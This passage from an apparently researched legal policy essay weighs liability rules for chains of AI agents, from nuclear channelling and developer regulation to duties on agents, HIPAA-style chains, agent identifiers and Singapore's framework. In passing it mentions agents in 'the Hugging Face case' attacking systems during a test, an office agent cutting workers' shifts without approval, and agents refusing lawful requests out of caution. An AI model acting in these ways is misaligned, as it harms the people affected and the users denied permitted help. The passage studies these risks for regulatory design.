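Nuclear law goes further than a non-delegable duty because it also protects everyone else in the chain from the victims' claims. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, the operator of a nuclear installation is liable for an accident without proof of fault, and victims can generally claim only from the operator or its insurer, an arrangement lawyers call channelling. If a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident, the operator can recover from the supplier only if their contract expressly allows it. The operator must have insurance or other financial security, and since 2022 the amended convention has normally required liability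 of at least €700 million. The Product Liability Directive does not apply to nuclear accidents that such conventions cover.

With channelling, victims don't have to work out which company caused the accident, and suppliers don't each have to buy insurance against it. If R were the operator in the test case, the applicant would have a claim against R and would not need to know that B exists. The same rule could cover a developer's tests by making the developer the operator of whatever it runs. It could also cover an agent that drifts into a new purpose.

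Compulsory insurance addresses one weakness in Shavell's model, which is that a company with few assets takes too little care. It can also give suppliers a reason to improve their products. Suppose R screens 20,000 applicants a year, its agent wrongly rejects one in a thousand, and each of those 20 people receives €15,000. The insurer expects to pay €300,000 a year. If a version of V's agent that queries unconfirmed records cut the errors to four, the expected cost would fall to €60,000, and the insurer could offer R a much lower premium for using it. But if only a quarter of victims file claims, the saving shrinks from €240,000 to €60,000, and insurance does nothing about people who never learn why an employer rejected them.

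The weakest point of channelling for agent chains is that B would have little reason to improve its labels. A nuclear operator chooses its suppliers years in advance and can inspect their work, whereas R had no contract with B through which to make demands or recover its loss.

The convention's rules on transport are a better model for sub-agents. When nuclear material travels from one installation to another, the sender remains liable until the receiving operator assumes liability under a written contract or, if the contract does not settle this, takes charge of the material. An equivalent rule would keep R liable for everything its agent sends out until another company expressly accepts responsibility for part of the task. B had accepted no responsibility, so R would still be liable. If R's agent could deal only with firms that accept responsibility, B would have to do so for its records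 to get the work.

Nuclear reactors have few operators, and they can afford large insurance policies. Requiring every employer that uses an AI recruiting agent to buy insurance could cost a ten-person firm more than the agent saves, particularly while insurers have little data on how often agents fail. The requirement would be easier to justify for agents that could injure many people at once.

### Regulating the large developer as a company

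Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the large AI developer the main regulated party for the most advanced systems and regulate its activities as a whole. They compare AI developers to banks rather than drug companies, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a pill does not usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does after it leaves the factory. Like a bank, a widely used AI system needs continuous monitoring.

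They also argue that a law's scope should not depend on the properties of a model. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly used too little computation to be covered by California's SB 1047. Under a computation threshold, regulators would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs and the production of artificial training data. A law that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. Some risks, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a spy stealing an important algorithm, do not come from a model at all.

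This design is most useful for addressing harm during tests. OpenAI would have been regulated because of its research spending, even if it never released or sold the model. A regulator could have set rules in advance on how to isolate a hacking test and when to warn a victim. The state laws on large developers already combine a threshold for models with one for revenue, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would allow broader duties covering the whole company.

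This approach does little about harm further down the chain. If M spent more than the $1 billion a year that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest as a threshold, it would have duties over its research and security, but V, B and R would have none. M could train its model to ask about unclear labels, but M could not know how B uses "possible match". Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach should not be the only one, and they leave out narrow systems such as those that process insurance claims.

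They are wary of duties on users because such duties can require companies to answer technical questions that even experts find hard, and can discourage employees from trying new uses. This is a good argument against making R write a technical assessment of M's model, but not against making R review rejections.

Overreach is a limited risk, since Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American firms develop the most advanced systems. The greater risk is leaving out a dangerous company. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that progress once came mainly from scaling up pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. This required scarce chips and energy, so regulators could see which companies were doing it and roughly predict the results. When developers change their methods, a trigger based on all research spending works better than one based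 on a count of training operations, but it would still miss a company that builds a dangerous system cheaply.

An industry body could write and enforce the detailed rules. An article in Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organization whose rules would be legally binding on all frontier developers. Developers could appeal to a supervising agency and then to the federal courts. The main worries are that the industry would control the body or that its rules would be stifling, and the article proposes to limit both risks through the way the body is governed.

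### Duties on the agent itself

The most radical proposal would place legal duties directly on AI agents. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that agents should be "legal actors", meaning that the law would treat an agent's actions as the agent's own and judge whether they broke a duty. This would not make the agent a legal person, because an entity can have duties without rights, just as young children have rights with few duties.

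Their main reason is that an advanced agent can reason about the law and adjust its behaviour. People don't blame an ordinary knife for a stabbing, but they think it would be reasonable to require a knife to retract its blade if it could do so and could tell that someone was about to use it for murder. Without such duties, a company could replace an employee who must obey the law with software that doesn't have to.

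Many offences require intent, which critics say software cannot have. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that intention may largely be a matter of function: a plan or disposition to pursue some end. They add that courts could adopt whichever test best protects people, without deciding what goes on in a machine's mind. This would matter in the Hugging Face case, where it is hard to show that OpenAI intended the attack. METR's evidence about the agents' motive might show that the agents themselves acted intentionally in this functional sense.

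An AI agent on its own cannot be a regulated party in the ordinary sense, because a regulator has no effective way to sanction it. The agent has no money for a fine and cannot go to prison, and deleting it may achieve little if its maker can immediately start an identical copy. A company responds to penalties because its owners lose money and its managers may lose their jobs, but a penalty that applies only to the agent has neither effect on the agent's owner.

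O'Keefe and colleagues would require developers and the people and companies that use agents to ensure that their agents follow the law, rather than rely on punishing software. They present this as a complement to holding those parties liable. The agent's duty sets the standard of behaviour, and a company answers for an agent that fails to meet it. They consider the proposal most useful where liability is a weak safeguard, as in government, which often has legal immunity.

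Another possible reply is to give agents assets, such as a compulsory fund from which victims could claim. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, compares the proposal with Spanish entities that have no legal personality, such as an undistributed inheritance, which Spanish tax law can treat as a taxpayer. The comparison supports the idea that an entity can have duties without legal personality, but an inheritance contains property from which to pay the tax. A company would have to provide the money for an agent's fund, and it might then treat the fund as the limit of what it owes.

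In the test case, an agent that followed the US credit-reporting rule on rejections would have shown B's record to the applicant before rejecting them, and the applicant could have pointed out the mistake. The duty would apply even though neither R nor V had anticipated B. But if the agent broke the rule, the law would still have to specify whether R or V answers for the breach.

The design could also overreach if every simple assistant had to obey every law. Its maker would have to test the assistant against rules it will rarely encounter, and the assistant might refuse lawful requests out of caution. O'Keefe and colleagues limit their firmest claim to high-stakes uses and to a broad set of requirements such as core parts of constitutional and criminal law. That claim would cover an agent that breaks into a company's computers, but it might not cover the credit-reporting rule that would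 have helped the applicant.

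## Rules that spread duties along the chain

When a law names one answerable party, the rejected applicant knows whom to complain to, but that party doesn't gain the means to prevent the next mistake. If R must answer for the rejection, it still can't retrain M's model or rewrite B's labels. A law can instead give each company in the chain a duty that fits what it knows and can change, or require the companies to tell one another what they know.

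### The argument from knowledge and control

The case for spreading duties has two premises:

- A regulator can fairly hold a party to a duty only if that party both knows about the risk and can control it.
- In an agent chain, the knowledge and the control lie with different companies.

If both are true, either several companies must have duties, or the company with control must be given the information it lacks.

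Reed and colleagues attribute the premise about fairness to *Locating fault for AI harms* (Fraser and Suzor, 2025) and say it requires a party to have knowledge and control at the same time. In the test case, M may know that its model tends to take unclear labels at face value, but only V and R know that the model is screening applicants.

The premise about fairness is too strong as a rule about who should pay. The Californian driver whose garage had botched the brakes knew nothing of the fault, and the court still held the driver responsible. The premise is more convincing for duties to take precautions, because nobody can guard against a risk they cannot learn about. Even then, it shouldn't excuse a company that could have asked, as R could have asked V how the agent finds outside services.

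A company that lacks control can also create it. Reed and colleagues argue that organizations must technically restrict what an agent can do, for example by limiting it to approved services, and that a policy of reviewing its decisions is not enough.

In *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*, Fraser argues that people often control the dangerous arrangements around an AI system. These are easier to foresee than the system's outputs, which Fraser accepts nobody directly foresees or controls. In Fraser's example, companies marketed companion chatbots to people with poor mental health, made them available to children and let users choose cruel personas. Anyone could see that these choices were dangerous without predicting a particular message.

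On this view, R knew that it was letting software reject people unread, and V knew that its agent would act on answers from firms V had never assessed. Neither had to foresee the words "possible match". Each company knew about and controlled its own part of the arrangement. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2026) reach a similar position in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*. They argue that no company has complete control or a complete overview, but many have some influence, so several can be responsible where nobody is under current law.

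The two premises are still not enough to support the conclusion, because missing knowledge and missing control call for different remedies. If R lacks a fact that V has, V can tell R, and R can then act alone. But disclosure can't enable R to retrain M's model, so if retraining is the sensible precaution, the law has to bind M directly. Bank K has neither the relevant knowledge nor the control, and a split between R and M is no reason to bind K. A lawmaker could also prevent part of the split by banning hiring agents from using unapproved services, which would make the agents safer but less useful.

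### What regulators could do

Reed and colleagues describe several ways regulators can extend duties to a deployer's suppliers, the mildest of which is through contracts. The FCA already requires financial firms to ensure that an outsourcing supplier discloses developments that could materially affect its work, cooperates with the regulator, and gives access to data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial customers, which brought the suppliers indirectly under the FCA's rules.

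Reed and colleagues expect AI suppliers to resist such terms for agents, because agents' unwanted actions are hard to predict. Although V can't promise that its agent will never misread a label, it can still agree to tell R when it changes the underlying model. Unequal bargaining power is harder to solve. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has warned that some companies selling directly to customers, perhaps small businesses, will lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk in their supply chain. A standard set of terms that every vendor of hiring agents had to offer would help a ten-person employer more than a duty to negotiate would.

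Another option is to extend a sector's own rules to its suppliers, as British financial regulators now do for a few critical ones. Reed and colleagues see two obstacles. Many AI suppliers are foreign, and their governments may object. Rules will also overlap and sometimes conflict if every national regulator extends its own to the same supplier. They think the approach could work in finance, because its regulators coordinate globally, but not for online content, where rules differ too much between countries.

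They also propose supervising agents while they run, with reviewers given live access to logs, test results and documentation, and possibly the power to suspend a system. They endorse the Mills Review's recommendation that the FCA develop its own AI supervisors, because people couldn't do this work at scale. Such a system might detect that rejections had risen at twenty employers on the day M updated its model, a pattern no single employer could see, but it would be much less likely to detect one misread label.

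All of these options require companies and regulators to share far more information, and that information can incriminate whoever supplies it. Reed and colleagues give the example of a bank that finds bias through monitoring that the FCA requires. The same finding could be evidence that the bank breached the FCA's rules, the AI Act and data protection law. This gives deployers even more reason not to look for problems. Lawmakers who want candid reports may have to limit how other regulators can use them.

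### Health records, critical suppliers and chemicals

US health-privacy law already spreads duties along a chain of organizations. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) at first regulated mainly health insurers and health care providers. Their contractors had duties only under contract, so the regulator couldn't fine a billing company that lost a hospital's records. Congress changed this in 2009. Under rules issued in 2013, the law directly binds any company that handles patients' records on behalf of a regulated organization (a "business associate") and every subcontractor that handles the records further down the chain.

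Suppose a hospital uses a billing company, which stores the records with a cloud company. The hospital needs a written contract with the billing company, and the billing company needs one with the cloud company. All three must keep electronic records secure, and the regulator can penalize any of them. In 2016, for example, a contractor that served nursing homes in Philadelphia agreed to pay $650,000 after a thief took an unprotected iPhone containing records of 412 residents. Other duties stay with one party, such as the hospital's duty to give patients a notice explaining how it uses their data.

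The rules would work fairly well for a sub-agent that nobody chose in advance. If a clinic's agent sent a patient's letter to an unknown firm's translation agent, the firm would normally become a business associate by handling the record for the clinic, even if it had signed nothing. The clinic would have broken the rules by sending the letter without a contract. The firm might not realize it had received a health record, and the law sets its lowest penalties for violations that a company couldn't reasonably have known about.

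Notice of a leak can take about six months to reach patients through such a chain. If the cloud company discovers a leak, it must tell the billing company without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. The billing company then generally has up to 60 days to tell the hospital, which has up to 60 days to tell the patients. An agent chain with five companies would need much shorter deadlines, or a rule that whoever discovers the problem tells everyone at once.

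The oversight of critical suppliers in finance covers fewer companies but imposes stricter duties on them. According to Reed and colleagues, a designated supplier must assess itself every year, test itself against disaster scenarios and rehearse its response to incidents. This approach could suit M if thousands of employers depended on its model. No regulator would designate B, because its closure would affect very few people.

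The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, spreads duties by requiring companies to pass information along the supply chain. A supplier of a hazardous substance must give its business customers a safety data sheet. When it learns of a new hazard, it must send an updated sheet to everyone it supplied in the previous 12 months. A customer must report new evidence of hazards to its supplier. It may also tell the supplier how it uses the substance, so that the supplier can assess that use. If it uses the substance outside the conditions the supplier assessed, it generally has to make its own assessment.

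A similar rule would have helped the hospital whose vendor recalibrated its surgical risk scores. The vendor would have had to notify the hospital, which could have passed the notice to the maker of the ward monitor. In the hiring case, M would tell V that its model sometimes treats unclear labels as facts, and V would tell M that it builds hiring software. But the hazards of a solvent change far less often than those of an agent whose vendor replaces the model every few months. B and V also had no dealings before their agents met, so B would have to attach the meaning of its labels to each answer in machine-readable form.

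### Identifiers, logs and investigations

Duties along a chain are hard to enforce if nobody can reconstruct the chain afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, especially because companies don't publish full information about how they manage risk.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared technical systems that would make agents traceable, much as number plates and registries connect cars to drivers. One part is identity binding, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. The name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when the law requires, as internet providers do with customers' details in criminal investigations.

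The identifier would belong to an instance, meaning one running copy of an agent with its own user, memory and tools. V's agent may be working for 500 employers at once, so the label "V's recruiting agent" alone wouldn't identify R. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) compares an instance's identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which is linked to that aircraft's history of incidents and maintenance. The identifier could also help investigators establish that an outsider had hijacked one copy, which matters when they decide whether to blame the vendor.

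Chan and colleagues point out that an identifier could connect sub-agents to the agent that created them. Today's tools mostly can't do this. An access token works for one service, so it can't track an agent across companies, and several users may share an internet address. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) adds that an ordinary digital key doesn't prove who is operating an agent or that its code is unaltered. Its prototype combines a biometric check of the operator with a cryptographic proof of which program ran. With such a proof, V could show that R had been running V's genuine software, even though that software misread the label.

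There are also no common rules yet for passing on authority. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no technical standard covers a delegation from start to finish, which in the test case would be from R's instruction to B's answer.

Identifiers show who took part, but an investigator also needs logs to find out what happened. To investigate the rejection, they would need B's definition of "possible match", the answer B sent and the entry that V's agent made on receiving it. Two companies hold these records, and a shared transaction number would let the investigator match them if both companies had to keep their logs for the same period.

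Somebody must also have the power to demand all the logs. US air accident investigations offer a model. The National Transportation Safety Board invites the airline and the manufacturers to take part, because they have the technical knowledge, but excludes their lawyers and insurers. Courts can't use the board's own report as evidence in a claim for damages, which gives the companies less reason to withhold information. An inquiry on that scale might make sense for a fault that affected thousands, though not for one rejected applicant.

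Chan and colleagues suggest finding such patterns by letting agents file incident reports. The company that runs one agent can't see what its messages do to another company's agent, and no intermediary monitors an agent running on somebody's own computer, so the other agents that interact with an agent may be the best source of evidence about its effects. But agents could also overwhelm a regulator with false reports, and attackers might use them to do this deliberately.

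### Who would have to register

On 4 November 2026, the Singaporean member of parliament Tin Pei Ling proposed a registry through which anyone could verify an agent's identity and mandate, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). Jasmin Lau, the minister who replied, said that agents cannot answer for the people they act for. She supported the proposal's aim but left open whether Singapore needs a national registry.

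Singapore is trying narrower systems. The government's technology agency is building an internal registry of the AI agents that public bodies use and the officers responsible for them. The Monetary Authority of Singapore is working with banks and AI firms on a system that checks an agent's identity and authority before a financial transaction goes through. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and others whether the internet's domain name system could identify agents.

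These systems would register different people. A public body can list its own agents without outside help, but the list doesn't help a stranger who receives a message from one of them. A check at the moment of payment would cover R's agent when it paid B but not when it rejected the applicant. Domain names would work across companies, but a domain name identifies whoever registered it. If V's agent used V's domain, B would still have to ask which employer the agent was working for.

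Any register will also miss some agents. Website owners could refuse unregistered agents but may not recognize them. Chan and colleagues note that tests for telling people from software are unreliable, and that an agent can write an ordinary program to visit the site in its place. They suggest separate channels for agents, which owners could make attractive by allowing faster access. An owner could then close the agent channel during an incident without shutting out human visitors.

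Requiring agents to identify themselves for every activity would also do harm. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people and deter whistleblowers, and that attackers could use identifiers to find valuable targets. A proportionate rule might let an unidentified agent read public pages but not make payments, sign contracts or obtain personal data. Anyone who let it do those things would be responsible.

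Being listed in a register is also not evidence of quality. Chan and colleagues cite the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

### Singapore's framework and scope by autonomy

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, launched in January 2026 and revised in May, is for organizations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It warns that accountability becomes diffuse when several companies are involved, and asks the deploying organization to define who is responsible for what, both among its staff and between itself and its vendors. The May version distinguishes companies that provide a platform for agents from those that build a system or app on one.

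According to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, the January version advised organizations to tie agents to a supervising person or department that authorizes their actions, and to clarify how they share risks and obligations with outside parties such as model developers. R would therefore name a recruitment manager for its agent and agree with V on who watches for model changes. This is sensible, but it depends on V's agreement and doesn't cover B. The framework is voluntary, though Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

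The framework's method of judging risk may be more useful to lawmakers than its advice on contracts. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal). An agent is riskier if it can change data as well as read it, reach outside systems, or take actions that are hard to undo. The organization's field is only one of several factors.

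Lawmakers could use these factors to decide which agents a law covers. The AI Act mostly regulates systems by their intended purpose, so it is hard to apply to the office agent that drifted into cutting slow packers' shifts. A test based on autonomy and tools would have covered that agent from the start, because the agent could change the shift records without approval.

A test based on autonomy and tools would miss other dangers. A program that only scores CVs has no tools and leaves the decision to a recruiter, yet it can disadvantage thousands of people. The test should therefore supplement a list of high-risk uses, not replace it. A crude version would also cover too much, including an assistant that books a dental appointment through an outside system without asking. Adding reversibility to the test would exclude this assistant, because its owner can cancel the appointment.

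One of IMDA's case studies suggests attaching duties to actions instead of whole agents. Dayos, an automation company, sorted its internal IT requests by how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, once the user confirms, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent finds the cause and an engineer approves the repair. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. By the same method, V's agent could schedule interviews alone but would need approval to reject someone because of a criminal record.

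Companies would adapt to whatever test the law used. V might divide its agent into ten sub-agents with one tool each, so the law would have to count the sub-agents' tools together. R might add an approval button that recruiters press without reading. IMDA recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond, which could reveal, for example, that a recruiter approved 400 rejections in ten minutes, or one every second and a half.

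### The test case, duty by duty

Suppose a law combined the more workable of these rules.

| Company | Duty | Effect on the rejection |
|---|---|---|
| M | Tell V about known weaknesses and about model changes | V could have tested how the agent handles unclear labels, if M knew of the problem |
| V | Let the agent use only identified services, and make it pause when damaging information is unconfirmed | The agent would have stopped at "possible match" |
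| B | Find out who is asking and why, and send the meaning of each label with the record | The agent would have received a plain statement that nobody had confirmed the identity |
| R | Have a person approve rejections based on outside records, and keep the logs | A recruiter would have seen the label before the applicant lost the job |
| K | Check that the payment was authorized | None |

V's duty to make the agent pause and R's duty to review the rejection could each have prevented the mistake alone. B's duty probably would have too, if V's agent had taken the explanation into account. M's duty would have helped only indirectly. No company would need to understand another's technology, and V and B would not need a contract with each other. The identifiers would also let R tell the applicant that the record came from B.

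### When everyone is responsible

The main objection to spreading duties is that when several companies share a duty, none of them takes responsibility for it. Giving each company a different task removes the worst of the problem, but the companies can still disagree about where one task ends and the next begins. B might say that it sent an explanation, V that the explanation arrived in a format its agent couldn't read, and R that V's instructions never mentioned labels. Each might have a reasonable argument while the applicant remains without a job.

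Companies may also check less carefully because others are checking. Suppose V, B and R can each catch 80% of such errors if they take care, and their checks are independent. Only 0.8% would get past all three. If each company relied on the others and caught only 40%, 21.6% would get through, slightly more than the 20% that a single careful company would miss.

The best reply is to keep the separate duties and also make one party answerable by default. Under a non-delegable duty, R would answer for the rejection whichever company had failed, and could recover its costs from V or B if either had broken its own duty. This would give R a reason to insist on identifiers and logs, because without them it couldn't prove which company had failed.

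If lawmakers released R as soon as it named the company at fault, the applicant would have to go from R to V to B, and R would put its effort into collecting evidence against its suppliers instead of reading rejections. But if R is always the first target, V and B might grow careless, so the regulator would have to penalize them for breaking their own duties even after R had compensated the applicant.

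The default party can't always be the deployer. When a family uses an agent at home, the provider is the better choice, and when a developer tests its own agents, the developer has to be the default. When 300 assistants overwhelm a surgery's booking page, there may be no suitable default, because no single company or patient caused the failure.
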